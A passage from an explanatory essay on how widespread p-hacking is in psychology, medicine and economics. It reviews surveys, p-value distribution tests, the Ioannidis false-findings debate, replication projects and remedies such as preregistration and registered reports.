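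The incentive had little effect on admission rates for the practices that respondents found easiest to defend, such as leaving out outcome measures, and more effect for those they found harder to defend. Among people who finished the survey, 94% with the incentive and 91% without it admitted to at least one practice. Most thought their actions were defensible. *Questionable research practices among italian research psychologists* (Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues, 2017) repeated the survey in Italy, where 88% of respondents admitted to at least one practice.

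The last column of the table is less reliable because two of the three figures it averages depend on guesses about other people. The figures are the admission rate, respondents' guesses about what share of colleagues had used the practice, and the admission rate divided by respondents' guesses about what share of users would admit it. If 30% admit to a practice and respondents think half of its users would admit it, the third figure is 60%. For falsifying data, including these guesses raised the estimate from the 1.7% who admitted it to 9%.

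Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, give a reason to distrust such guesses. They asked 35 Dutch graduate students what percentage of hypothesis tests involved each practice. That percentage should be much lower than the percentage of researchers who have ever used the practice, since few researchers use it in every study. But the students' answers were nearly the same as the percentages of researchers that John and colleagues had found. The students were probably going by how familiar or plausible each practice sounded.

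### "Ever" and "how often"

Fiedler and Schwarz mainly object that the American survey used the number of people who had ever engaged in a practice as a measure of how common it was. Nearly everyone has told a lie, but that does not mean most statements are lies. Estimating how common a practice is also requires knowing how often people use it.

They also thought the questions were ambiguous. A careful researcher who runs dozens of side analyses can't publish them all, so she may truthfully say that she left out some measures. The question about letting earlier results influence whether to collect more data did not say whether the new data belonged to the same study, so nobody could honestly answer "no". People also feel awkward about giving the same answer ten times in a row, so some may look for a question to answer "yes" to.

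Fiedler and Schwarz surveyed 1,138 German psychologists with reworded questions, such as one about leaving out measures "relevant for a finding". Anyone who said they had used a practice then estimated the percentage of their published findings in which they had used it. While 47% said they had ever claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, they had done so in only 10% of findings. For rounding down p-values, the figures were 22% and 3.9%. Across all ten practices, the share of researchers who had ever used a practice was about five times the share of findings in which it was used.

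John and colleagues also ran a smaller survey of 133 people at a conference, in which some respondents answered on a scale from "never" to "frequently" instead of yes or no. Of the answers that admitted a practice, 64% were "once or twice" and only 10% were "frequently". But respondents given the scale admitted to an average of six out of 25 practices, compared with fewer than four for those who answered yes or no. Evidently, some people who have done something once or twice answer "no" when the only alternative is "yes".

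The German figures have problems too. Few people can remember what percentage of their findings involved a particular shortcut, and if researchers underreport using a shortcut at all, they probably also underreport how often they used it. If each practice affected 10% of findings, the total share p-hacked could be higher, because different findings may involve different practices. Researchers also have no reason to p-hack when their first analysis is significant, so a practice used in a small share of all findings could have been used in a large share of those that would otherwise not have been significant.

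None of these surveys measures how much researchers p-hack in a given study, which is the issue behind Schimmack's objection on Replication Index to the 61% figure. A researcher who admits to four practices may have used all of them in every study, or each one in a different study, years apart.

### Surveys beyond psychology

In late 2018, *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (Schneider, Allum and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in Britain, the United States, Croatia and Austria, from all fields. It asked about questionable research practices in recent publications instead of whole careers, and measured separately how many people used a practice and how often they used it. Nine out of ten respondents had used at least one practice, and the typical respondent had used three of the nine in their version of the questionnaire. The frequency of use was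 about a third of the share of respondents who had used a practice at all. Schneider and colleagues conclude that most researchers use some of these practices, but that few use any particular one systematically.

The response rate was 22% in Denmark and 4% elsewhere. Researchers with something to hide may have been less willing to take part, although the answers from Denmark and from elsewhere followed a very similar pattern.

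*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) is a survey of 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands. Respondents rated how often they had used each of 11 questionable research practices in the previous three years, from 1 ("never") to 7 ("always"). A score of 5 or more counted as frequent use, and 51.3% of respondents reported frequent use of at least one practice.

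Most of the practices had nothing to do with p-values, so the survey doesn't show that half of Dutch researchers regularly p-hack. The most common, at 17.5%, was failing to submit valid negative studies for publication, which is selective reporting but not p-hacking. The top five also included inadequate notes (14.5%) and poor supervision of junior colleagues (15%), which doesn't necessarily raise the supervisor's own false positive rate above 5%.

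Survey questions vary so widely that pooling the results does not help much. Schneider and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of the share of researchers who admit to at least one questionable practice. The earlier estimate was 34% and the later one was 12.5%, both far below the roughly 90% in the surveys of psychologists.

Estimates also depend on how many practices a survey asks about. *Bestiary of Questionable Research Practices in Psychology* (Nagy, Hergert and colleagues, 2025) aims to list them all, starting from a workshop of 37 researchers. It describes 40 practices, from biased choices of measurement at the planning stage to publishing the same study several times, and classes 13 of them as p-hacking. Some were not in the American survey, such as trying several seeds for a random-number generator and keeping the one that gives the best result. A short questionnaire can miss p-hacking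 that a longer one would find, but a longer one will also count more people who have used other questionable practices and never p-hacked.

### What p-hacking should look like in p-values

Published p-values can provide evidence of p-hacking without relying on researchers' memory or honesty about their own habits. If researchers push results just past the significance threshold, more p-values than expected should lie just below 0.05.

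A p-curve, which Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced, is the distribution of the significant p-values from a set of studies. If there is no effect and no p-hacking, all p-values are equally likely, so the curve is flat. If there is a real effect, very small p-values are the most common and the curve slopes down towards 0.05. Statisticians call this right-skewed, because the long tail is on the right. P-hacking can add a bump to either curve just below 0.05.

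Suppose 2,000 laboratories study something that has no effect, and 200 others study a real effect with 50% power. Each group should produce about 100 significant results. Now suppose half the laboratories in each group with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 drop an outlier or two and report a p-value just under 0.05.

| p-value | No effect | Real effect | No effect, p-hacked | Real effect, p-hacked |
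|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.01 | 20 | 54 | 20 | 54 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.03 to 0.04 | 20 | 9 | 20 | 9 |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 20 | 7 | 70 | 19 |
| Share below 0.025 | 50% | 78% | 33% | 70% |

The simplest p-curve test checks whether more than half of the significant p-values are below 0.025. If clearly more than half are, the set has "evidential value", meaning that chance alone, with no real effect in any study, is unlikely to explain the results. The test assumes that the p-values are independent and that researchers and journals select results only for being significant, not for having especially small p-values.

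In the last column, the test finds evidential value even though p-hacking produced 12 of the 112 significant results. A right-skewed p-curve therefore doesn't rule out p-hacking. To find p-hacking when there are real effects, a researcher has to look for the bump by comparing how many p-values fall just below 0.05 with how many fall slightly further down.

### Looking on both sides of the threshold

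The caliper test, which Gerber and Malhotra applied to sociology journals in 2008, also uses results that missed significance. It works with z-scores, the number of standard errors between a result and zero, where 1.96 corresponds to p = 0.05. A researcher counts the results in a narrow band on each side of 1.96. The two counts should be nearly equal, because neither chance nor a real effect would produce an abrupt change at 1.96.

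An excess on the significant side shows that somebody selected results, but not how. Suppose each band should contain 100 results. If journals reject half of the near misses, readers will see 100 just-significant results and 50 near misses. If researchers instead p-hack a third of the near misses into significance, readers will see about 133 just-significant results and 67 near misses. Both ratios are about two to one, so the caliper test can't distinguish publication bias from p-hacking.

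Brunner and Schimmack's z-curve method uses the whole range of significant z-scores. When there is no effect, these scores are most common just above 1.96 and quickly become rarer at higher values. When well-powered studies test real effects, the most common scores are larger. P-hacking adds extra results just above 1.96. The method fits a mixture of bell curves to the significant results, estimates the average power of the studies that produced them, and calculates how many non-significant results there should have been. If 100 significant results came from studies with an average power of 40%, researchers must have run about 250 studies, and about 150 should have been non-significant. If journals contain only ten of these, the other 140 went unpublished or researchers p-hacked some of them into significance.

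Like p-curve, z-curve assumes that selection depends only on whether a result is significant. P-hacking breaks this assumption, and the cluster of z-scores it tends to produce just above 1.96 looks much like the results of low-powered studies.

### A bump across the sciences

Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, used a program to extract p-values from all the open-access papers in PubMed, a database of mainly biomedical research. To keep papers with many tests from dominating, they randomly chose one p-value per results section and averaged over 1,000 such draws. They compared the number of p-values between 0.045 and 0.05 with the number between 0.04 and 0.045. Without p-hacking, the higher range should contain no more p-values than the lower one.

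| Field | All significant p-values | 0.04 to 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.05 | Excess as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and health | 61,997 | 1,477 | 1,785 | 0.5% |
| Biology | 14,636 | 350 | 423 | 0.5% |
| Multidisciplinary | 28,002 | 638 | 750 | 0.4% |
| Psychology | 1,842 | 29 | 50 | 1.1% |

The excess was statistically significant in all four of these fields and across the 14 fields together, so Head and colleagues concluded that p-hacking is widespread. But only about a quarter of the significant p-values were above 0.025, compared with the half expected if there were no real effects. In medicine, the excess was 308 results out of nearly 62,000. P-hacking must have produced somewhat more than that, because without it the band nearer 0.05 would have been slightly smaller than the other. This method also detects only p-hacking that ends just below the threshold.

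Head and colleagues also examined 12 sets of studies that evolutionary biologists had pooled in meta-analyses. Only one set, on whether animals choose mates similar to themselves, showed a significant bump, with 17 p-values in the upper band and seven in the lower. That set had 318 p-values below 0.025 and 82 above, so p-hacking probably exaggerated the effect without creating it. Across all 12 sets, the bump disappeared when the researchers removed 16 results that the original articles had reported as p < 0.05 when the true value was larger. Rounding p-values down, the mildest strategy in Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations, may therefore account for much of the bump across these sets.

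### How solid is the bump?

The text-mined result depends on where the bands begin and end. Many authors round p-values to two decimal places, so values of exactly 0.04 and 0.05 are especially common, and Head and colleagues' bands left out both. They excluded 0.05 because they suspected that many authors do not regard it as significant. In a 2017 reanalysis, Hartgerink compared a narrow band ending at 0.04 with one ending at 0.05, including both values, and found no excess near 0.05. He called the evidence for this form of p-hacking ambiguous at best, but did not conclude that p-hacking was absent. Both sides had defensible reasons for their choice of bands, so the dispute is itself a small example of forking paths.

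A missing bump doesn't rule out p-hacking either, as Bishop and Thompson showed with simulations in 2016. Suppose coffee does nothing and the psychologist tests ten unrelated outcomes. If she stops at the first significant one, its p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.05, so the p-curve is flat. If she runs all ten and reports the smallest p-value, she finds a significant result 40% of the time, and 56% of those results have p-values below 0.025, so her p-curve slopes slightly in the direction a real effect would produce.

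A bump in p-values just under 0.05 appears when researchers run successive analyses on nearly the same data, for example after dropping outliers or adding a few participants. The p-value then changes in small steps, so a researcher who stops at the first significant result usually ends up just under the threshold. Methods that rely on this bump are therefore worst at detecting when researchers choose among unrelated outcomes, one of the practices that raise the false positive rate most.

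### Economics, method by method

Economists often can't run experiments, so they use several other methods to separate cause from coincidence. Some of these methods give researchers more choice than others in how to analyze the data. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020) collected more than 21,000 tests from 25 leading economics journals and compared the methods' results near the significance thresholds.

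They found the strongest signs of selection in studies that use instrumental variables. In this method, a researcher finds an outside factor that affects the supposed cause but has no other route to the outcome. In a study of education and wages, for example, the factor might be how far people live from a college. The researcher has to choose and defend this factor, and can often try several. Difference-in-differences studies, which compare changes over time in places with and without a new policy, also looked problematic, but less so. Randomised experiments looked better, as did regression discontinuity studies, which compare people just above and just below a cut-off such as an exam pass mark.

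Because the tests came from the same journals, a general preference among editors for significant results does not easily explain the differences between methods. Editors might still be stricter about significance for some methods than for others, so the comparison does not completely isolate p-hacking. Brodeur and colleagues found no sign that the five most prestigious journals were better than the rest or that the problem was shrinking over time.

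### Ten years of p-curves

If p-hacking had produced all the findings on a topic, the topic's p-curve should be flat or slope upwards. For the 2026 Replication Index review *What a Decade of P-Curve Tells Us About False-Positive Psychology*, Schimmack read 142 articles that cite the original p-curve paper, choosing the most cited and the most recent. Of these, 45 reported a p-curve with clear results, and all 45 found evidential value. A search of 990 abstracts found none that reported a flat curve.

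This is evidence against the idea that entire literatures rest on nothing, but we can learn little from it about how common p-hacking is. A set of studies can have evidential value even if only some of them examine real effects and p-hacking exaggerates the rest. Schimmack gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it. The p-curve for studies of ego depletion shows evidential value, yet even the psychologists who proposed the theory could not replicate the effect. He also found that more of the articles wrongly treated p-curve as a test for bias (28) than described it correctly.

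The perfect record may itself result from selective reporting. Reporting a p-curve is optional, so an author who gets a flat one may leave it out. Schimmack considers this the most plausible way the record could mislead, and suggests computing p-curves for meta-analyses that did not report one.

Morey and Davis-Stober raised a more basic problem in 2025. They showed that the commonly used p-curve tests, which combine p-values in more complicated ways than counting those below 0.025, lack properties that any reasonable test should have. One is monotonicity, meaning that stronger evidence in the individual studies should never weaken the overall verdict. They recommend that researchers stop using these tests. Their criticism makes the 45 verdicts less trustworthy, though it does not affect histograms of p-values.

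### Repeating a dozen studies

Another way to look for p-hacking is to pick published studies at random, go through their methods and data, and run them again. Clearer Thinking's Transparent Replications project did this with 12 psychology studies. *Is Tackling “Importance Hacking” the Next Frontier in Improving Psychology Research?* reports that ten of them replicated and that the team found no evidence of p-hacking in any. More often, the team found that articles had made real results sound more important than they were.

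Twelve studies are too few to show that p-hacking has vanished. If researchers had p-hacked 22% of the studies Clearer Thinking could have picked, a random sample of twelve would still include none of those about 5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with any rate from zero to roughly a fifth, or higher if the team missed some cases. But it is hard to reconcile with a rate of 50%, because then only about one in 4,000 such samples would contain no p-hacked studies.

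Clearer Thinking suspects that p-hacking has declined in top journals because researchers now know about it and many preregister their analyses. Psychologists are less optimistic: when Clearer Thinking asked them about papers from the previous year in the top five journals, they guessed on average that 26% would fail to replicate because of p-hacking, honest mistakes, bad luck or other causes besides fraud. Only about 100 of the more than 2,500 people the team emailed answered that question.

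### What range is plausible in each field

The surveys allow a rough estimate for psychology around 2012. Six of the ten practices in the American survey are forms of p-hacking: leaving out outcomes, leaving out conditions, adding data, stopping early, excluding data and rounding down. Dividing their admission rates by five, the ratio from the German survey, suggests that each practice affected about 5% to 13% of findings. The share affected by at least one would be about 13% if the practices always occurred together and about 48% if they never did. Ambiguous questions inflate these figures, while reluctance to confess lowers them, and nobody knows which error is larger. For recent papers in top psychology journals, the dozen replications suggest a rate between zero and about 20%.

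In medicine and biology, p-values reveal very little about how common p-hacking is. The bump just below 0.05 is either about half a percent of significant results or nothing, depending on which bands of p-values are compared, and neither figure puts a limit on the amount of p-hacking that leaves no bump. Trial registries are more informative. The 2023 review estimated how often registered studies changed a primary outcome and how often the change favoured a significant result. Multiplying these estimates implies that about 14% to 24% of registered studies made a change that favoured a significant result, though some of those changes will have been innocent.

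In economics, the evidence is good enough to rank research methods by how common p-hacking is, but not to give a percentage, because test results near the significance threshold reflect both p-hacking and publication bias. Most other fields have only broad surveys, which count poor note-taking together with unreported outcomes, so any figure for p-hacking in those fields would be a guess.

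## Working out how many published findings are false

The false discovery share, which is the proportion of significant findings in a literature that are false, depends on the false positive rate, statistical power, and the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true. Knowing exactly how often researchers p-hack would therefore not be enough to work out how many published findings are false.

### From 5% to 36%

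Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With 80% power, they detect 80 of the 100 real effects. With alpha at 5%, they also get significant results for 45 of the 900 false hypotheses. Of their 125 significant findings, 45 are false, or 36%, although nobody p-hacked or hid anything. If π is the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true, the general formula is

false discovery share = alpha × (1 − π) / [alpha × (1 − π) + power × π]

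If all the researchers p-hack, we can replace alpha in the formula with 30.9%, the false positive rate that Simmons and colleagues found in simulations when they combined three p-hacking choices. The same choices also give researchers more chances to detect real effects, so we assume power rises to 90%.

| | 10% of hypotheses true | 50% true |
|---|---|---|
| No p-hacking (5% false positives, 80% power) | 45 of 125 findings false (36%) | 25 of 425 (6%) |
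| P-hacking (30.9% false positives, 90% power) | 278 of 368 (76%) | 155 of 605 (26%) |

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, explains this more simply. A significant result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by power divided by the false positive rate. This multiplier is 0.80/0.05 = 16 without p-hacking, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 16 to 9, but only 2.9 with p-hacking.

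### Why most findings might be false

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis used this reasoning in the best-known paper on the subject. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, builds his argument from five premises:

1. A research finding is any relationship that reaches statistical significance, usually at the 0.05 level.
2. In many fields, researchers test far more false hypotheses than true ones.
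3. Many studies are small or look for small effects, so their power is low.
4. Bias turns a proportion u of the analyses that should have been negative into reported findings, and does so equally often whether or not the effect is real.
5. Several teams often study the same question, and the team that finds something gets the attention.

Statistical power, the significance threshold (alpha) and the ratio of true to false hypotheses tested (R) are enough to make most findings false in some fields. A finding is more likely true than false only if power × R is greater than alpha. With 20% power and an alpha of 0.05, that requires more than one in five hypotheses to be true.

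Bias makes this worse by raising the false positive rate to alpha + u(1 − alpha), which is 33.5% when u is 30%. The 30.9% in the p-hacking example corresponds to a u of about 27%. Ioannidis applied the formula to several kinds of study, using values he considered plausible. The last column below shows the result without bias.

| Type of study | Hypotheses true | Power | u | Findings false | If u were 0 |
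|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good randomised trial | 50% | 80% | 10% | 15% | 6% |
| Meta-analysis of good trials | 67% | 95% | 30% | 15% | 3% |
| Meta-analysis of small, inconclusive studies | 25% | 80% | 40% | 59% | 16% |
| Small early trial, well run | 17% | 20% | 20% | 77% | 56% |
| Exploratory epidemiology | 9% | 80% | 30% | 80% | 38% |
| Search through thousands of genes | 0.1% | 20% | 80% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

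The claim in his title follows if most research resembles the bottom four rows. But he chose the values of u and the proportions of true hypotheses as illustrations and did not measure them.

### Did he prove it?

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature*, agree that more medical findings are false than many people suspect, but deny that Ioannidis proved that most are. They point out that findings come out mostly true only for the studies he gave at least a 50% prior chance of being right. They attribute much of his result to the bias term, u. With 80% power, a significant finding multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 16 if there is no bias, but by only 5.7 if u is 10% and 2.6 if u is 30%. At those levels of bias, hardly any study can make an unlikely hypothesis believable. Because the choice of u affects the result so much, they want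 evidence for the values he used.

They also object that u lumps together very different practices. Suppose a trial of a heart drug finds no significant effect on deaths (p = 0.20) but a clear improvement in heart function (p = 0.001). An article that reports both results but emphasises heart function gives readers all the evidence. One that omits the deaths misleads readers about deaths, but its claim about heart function stands. The kind of false finding the model describes arises only if researchers manipulate the result for deaths until it is significant.

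Their other main objection is that the model treats every significant result as equally strong evidence. By their calculations, a p-value of exactly 0.05 multiplies the odds that a finding is true by 2.7, and one of 0.001 multiplies them by 99. Accounting for this difference makes findings with tiny p-values more credible than Ioannidis estimated, and those just under 0.05 less credible.

Ioannidis (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply*, reports that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. He adds that even without chance errors, most findings would be false unless u, the proportion of would-be negative results that bias turns into positive findings, was smaller than R, the ratio of true to false hypotheses tested. With one true hypothesis for every nine false ones, u would have to be below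 11%.

That limit assumes that u stays the same as the significance threshold gets stricter, which is reasonable for fraud but not for p-hacking. In the Simmons simulations, lowering the threshold to 0.01 cut the false positive rate for the same three choices from 30.9% to 8.4%, equivalent to cutting u from 27% to about 7%.

The two sides also disagree about whether findings are less reliable in "hot" fields, where many teams compete. Suppose ten teams each test all 1,000 hypotheses, without p-hacking. Together they get 800 true positives and 450 false ones, so 36% of their findings are false. Goodman and Greenland are right that this is the same share as with one team. But for all 100 true hypotheses and about 361 of the false ones, at least one of the ten teams finds an effect. If journals publish only one positive result per hypothesis, 78% of the published findings are false, which is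 closer to what Ioannidis had in mind.

### Estimates from published p-values

Jager and Leek (2013), in *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, tried to measure the share of discoveries that are false instead of calculating it from assumed inputs. They collected 5,322 p-values from abstracts in five leading medical and epidemiological journals and modeled the significant ones as a mixture of a flat p-curve from false hypotheses and a sloping one from true hypotheses. In the mixture that best fitted the data, 14% of the significant results were false positives.

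P-hacking can distort this method's results, as it can with p-curves. If researchers publish the smallest of several p-values, the method may count some of their false positives as true. It also can't reliably distinguish an effect of exactly zero from a tiny effect in a study with low power.

To get around the second problem, *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (Schimmack and Bartoš, 2023) estimates the largest share of significant results that could be false positives, given the data. Suppose 100 tests produce 30 significant results. The share is largest if every test of a true hypothesis was significant, so that all 70 non-significant results came from false hypotheses. Since 95% of tests of false hypotheses are non-significant, there must have been about 74 such tests. About 3.7 of them would have given false positives, which is about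 12% of the 30 significant results.

Schimmack and Bartoš used a statistical method called z-curve to account for unpublished non-significant results. They took one p-value from each of 6,056 clinical trial abstracts and estimated that at most 13% of the significant findings were false, with an interval from 8% to 21%.

Schimmack's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* analysed 2,059 significant results and concluded that at most about a quarter were false. It also simulated a field in which half the hypotheses were true and every researcher used all four of the Simmons choices. There, 39% of findings were false, and results clustered just above the significance threshold much more than in the real data. This is good evidence against p-hacking on that scale throughout psychology, though milder p-hacking could still be common.

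The true share could be higher than a quarter. In another of Schimmack's simulations, half the findings were false, but z-curve's best estimate of the maximum was 34%, though its interval reached 71%. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) notes that z-curve's estimate of how many tests were significant before selection is systematically biased in some situations. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) shows that z-curve's resampling method can produce intervals that miss the true value more often than they should.

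In *Let's stop talking about published research findings being true or false* (2017), Gelman doubts that anyone should be counting true and false findings, because statistical claims are only loosely linked to scientific hypotheses. For example, if coffee helps people recall a hundredth of a word more, the null hypothesis is false, but few people would say that coffee helps memory.

### Are true hypotheses just rare?

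Researchers who repeat a study of a nonexistent effect will usually find nothing, so a high false discovery share should lead to many failed replications. Ulrich and Miller (2020) argue in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* that replication rates are low mostly because researchers test few true hypotheses. They find p-hacking less important because it raises power as well as the false positive rate, and the two changes partly cancel out.

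They modelled four practices: hiding unsuccessful studies, hiding outcomes, optional stopping and removing outliers. With no more than eight attempts per researcher, each practice usually had a modest effect on the replication rate. The proportion of true hypotheses had a larger effect and could move the rate almost anywhere between 0 and 100%.

The worked example supports them only in part. The table shows the share of significant findings that would replicate if each replication had 90% power and an alpha of 5%. The last two rows add a field where studies have only 20% power. In one row, researchers run a single study, and in the other they run up to five and publish one that worked.

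| | 10% of hypotheses true | 50% true |
|---|---|---|
| No p-hacking, 80% power | 59% | 85% |
| P-hacking, 90% power | 26% | 68% |
| One study, 20% power | 31% | 73% |
| Up to five studies, 20% power each | 26% | 69% |

In the low-power field, hiding unsuccessful studies lowers the replication rate by only about five percentage points, because running five studies raises the chance of detecting a real effect from 20% to 67%. The proportion of true hypotheses affects the rate far more. But when power is already 80%, extra studies can raise it by at most 20 points. P-hacking then lowers the replication rate by 33 points if true hypotheses are rare, more than the 26 points that separate the two columns without p-hacking. Ulrich and Miller acknowledge this exception and note that the effect would be much smaller if only some researchers p-hacked.

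Their case also depends on true hypotheses being rare, and they cite several estimates of around 10% for psychology. One of these, by Johnson and colleagues (2017), comes from 70 replications. According to Schimmack, its statistical model did not include p-hacking, so any replication failures that p-hacking caused would have made true hypotheses look rarer than they were.

### What happened when researchers repeated the studies

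In the best-known replication project, published in 2015, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original results 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). Fewer than 30% of the social psychology results replicated, compared with about half of those in cognitive psychology. In 2018, Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* and replicated about 62%.

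A larger project called SCORE published its results in April 2026. It sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from criminology to psychology. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), researchers tried to replicate 164 of the papers with independent data and succeeded for 49% of them. A replication succeeded if its result was significant and had the same pattern as the original. Expressed as correlations, the effects were 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. No field did consistently better across SCORE's checks, which included the reanalyses by Aczel and colleagues.

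The share of false findings implied by a 49% replication rate depends on the replications' power, which is their chance of detecting a real effect. The formula implies that about 48% of the original findings were false if power was 90%, but only 20% if it was 60%. Power may well be lower than planned when replicators rely on an exaggerated original estimate. For example, a study of 164 people has a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, but slightly less than a 50% chance if the true correlation is 0.15. Schimmack's estimate that at most a quarter of findings in psychology are false is therefore compatible with a replication rate of about half.

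### What a failed replication can tell us

A failed replication may not mean that the original finding was false. In the worked example, when half the hypotheses are true and nobody p-hacks, about 64 of the 425 significant findings fail to replicate. Of these, 40 are real effects that the replication missed, and the other 24 are false positives.

The effect may also be real but depend on the people, place or time. For example, coffee might help the memory of students who rarely drink it but not those who drink it daily. Or the original researchers may have made a mistake. In another part of SCORE, researchers repeated the original analyses of 143 papers and got at least approximately the same result for 74%. The figure was 91% when the data and code were available and 38% when they had to reconstruct the dataset from public sources, so missing information, rather than errors in the papers,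 probably explains some of the failures.

A low replication rate across a field does not show that its researchers p-hack. In the table of replication rates, 31% of findings replicate in the field with 20% power, few true hypotheses and no p-hacking, compared with 68% in the field where everyone p-hacks but half the hypotheses are true. To show that p-hacking caused a failed replication, a critic would need evidence of what the original researchers did, such as a registered plan that differs from the article.

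Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agree with Ioannidis's conclusion but show that a successful replication makes a finding more likely to be true. In the worst case in the worked example, 76% of the original findings are false. Among those that pass one replication with 90% power and no p-hacking, 15% are false.

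## Committing to the analysis in advance

A researcher who fixes her test before seeing the data keeps her false positive rate at 5%, but readers need a way to know that she did. Remedies differ in how much she has to decide beforehand and in who checks. With the mildest, she mostly has to describe what she did.

### Disclosing the choices

In 2011, Simmons and colleagues proposed six rules for authors:

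1. Decide before collecting data when to stop, and report the rule.
2. Collect at least 20 observations per group, or explain why that would cost too much.
3. List every variable collected.
4. Report every experimental condition, including any that failed.
5. When leaving out observations, also give the result with them included.
6. When adjusting for another variable, also give the result without the adjustment.

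"False-Positive Psychology" suggests using the word "only" when listing a study's measures, as in "participants reported only their age and gender", to assure readers that the list is complete. A researcher who falsely writes "only" has lied in print, which could end her career, whereas leaving out a measure without that word is just an omission. The paper also asks reviewers to tolerate untidy results, because demanding perfect ones gives researchers a reason to p-hack.

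Simmons and colleagues rejected four other remedies. Lowering alpha according to the number of choices a researcher had used would require counting those choices, which nobody can do. Bayesian statistics would add choices, such as the prior, and give researchers a second set of analyses to try. Posting the data would leave the checking to readers, who would have to reanalyse the Beatles experiment to learn how much father's age mattered. A journal that lets authors leave a group out of the article would presumably also let them leave it out of the posted data. Conceptual replications, which test the same idea in a different way, would let researchers pick new outcomes and groups.

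Disclosure doesn't lower the false positive rate of a flexible analysis. If the psychologist tests ten unrelated outcomes and lists them all, she still has a 40% chance of at least one false positive, but readers can take that into account. Disclosure rules also can't reveal whole studies that she never reported. By 2018, Nelson and colleagues were advocating preregistration as well as disclosure.

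### What a preregistration has to fix

To preregister a study, a researcher posts a dated entry in a public registry with her hypotheses and planned analyses before she sees the data. The entry removes a degree of freedom only if it is specific enough for a reader to notice when she departs from it. Here are two possible entries for the coffee experiment.

| | Vague entry | Tight entry |
|---|---|---|
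| Hypothesis | Coffee affects memory | Students given coffee and students given decaf will differ in average words recalled |
| Sample | At least 40 students | 20 per group, with no test until all 40 have finished |
| Outcome | Memory performance | Words recalled straight after the list, counting those with one wrong letter |
| Exclusions | Inattentive students | Only students who leave before the recall test |
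| Adjustments | Relevant background variables | None |
| Test | Compare the groups | One two-sided t-test, significant if p ≤ 0.05 |

The psychologist could follow the vague entry exactly and still choose between immediate and delayed recall, add ten students per group, and adjust for gender or test whether the effect differs by gender. Together, those three choices produced a false-positive rate of 30.9% in the Simmons simulations. Under the tight entry, she has to keep the student who dozed off in the planned analysis. If that gives p = 0.12, she can still report that dropping the student gives p = 0.04, but readers will know which test she had planned.

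A precise plan can still have a high false positive rate, for example if it lists ten unrelated outcomes and counts any significant one as a success. But the plan lets readers count the tests, so they can apply the Bonferroni correction.

### Accepting an article before the results exist

Preregistration doesn't oblige anyone to publish the study. A Registered Report addresses this by having the journal make its decision before the data are collected. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, the researcher first submits her introduction, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers can still improve the design at this stage. If they and the editor approve, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the results, provided she follows the plan. Later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval, though she may add exploratory analyses. *Cortex* launched the format in 2013,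 and over 300 journals now offer it.

The parapsychologist Martin Johnson introduced an early version of registered reports at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) describe his version and compare the journal's registered and unregistered articles over 17 years. They found what they call circumstantial evidence that registration reduced questionable practices.

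### Holding back data or labels

A researcher who doesn't know enough to write a detailed plan can split her data at random. She explores one part freely, picks one analysis, and runs it once on the other part, the hold-out sample. That test has a 5% false positive rate however many analyses she tried on the first part, because the hold-out data had no influence on her choice. If she doesn't like the result, changes the analysis and tests the hold-out sample again, that rate no longer holds.

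Splitting the data reduces statistical power. With 40 students, the psychologist would have only 10 per group left for the final test, and her chance of detecting a 2.7-word effect would fall from 79% to just under half. Simmons and colleagues recommend a similar approach that avoids this loss but requires a second study. The researcher explores in one experiment, then repeats the exact design and analysis that worked with new participants.

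Blind analysis hides the result instead of part of the data. An assistant shuffles the labels "coffee" and "decaf" among the students before the psychologist opens the file. She can see that one student dozed off and that several misspelled words, and she decides how to handle both, but she can't learn anything about coffee from the gap between the shuffled groups. Once she has made every choice, the assistant restores the labels and she runs the test. Renaming the groups "A" and "B" wouldn't be enough, because that hides only which group drank coffee. She could still calculate the two-sided p-value, which doesn't depend on the names, and drop students until it fell below 0.05.

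Unlike preregistration, blind analysis lets a researcher respond to problems she didn't foresee. It works only if she doesn't look at the real labels early, and it doesn't make her publish a disappointing result.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Most of the evidence on whether these remedies work comes from comparing studies that used them with studies that did not. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance, but none of the earlier ones.

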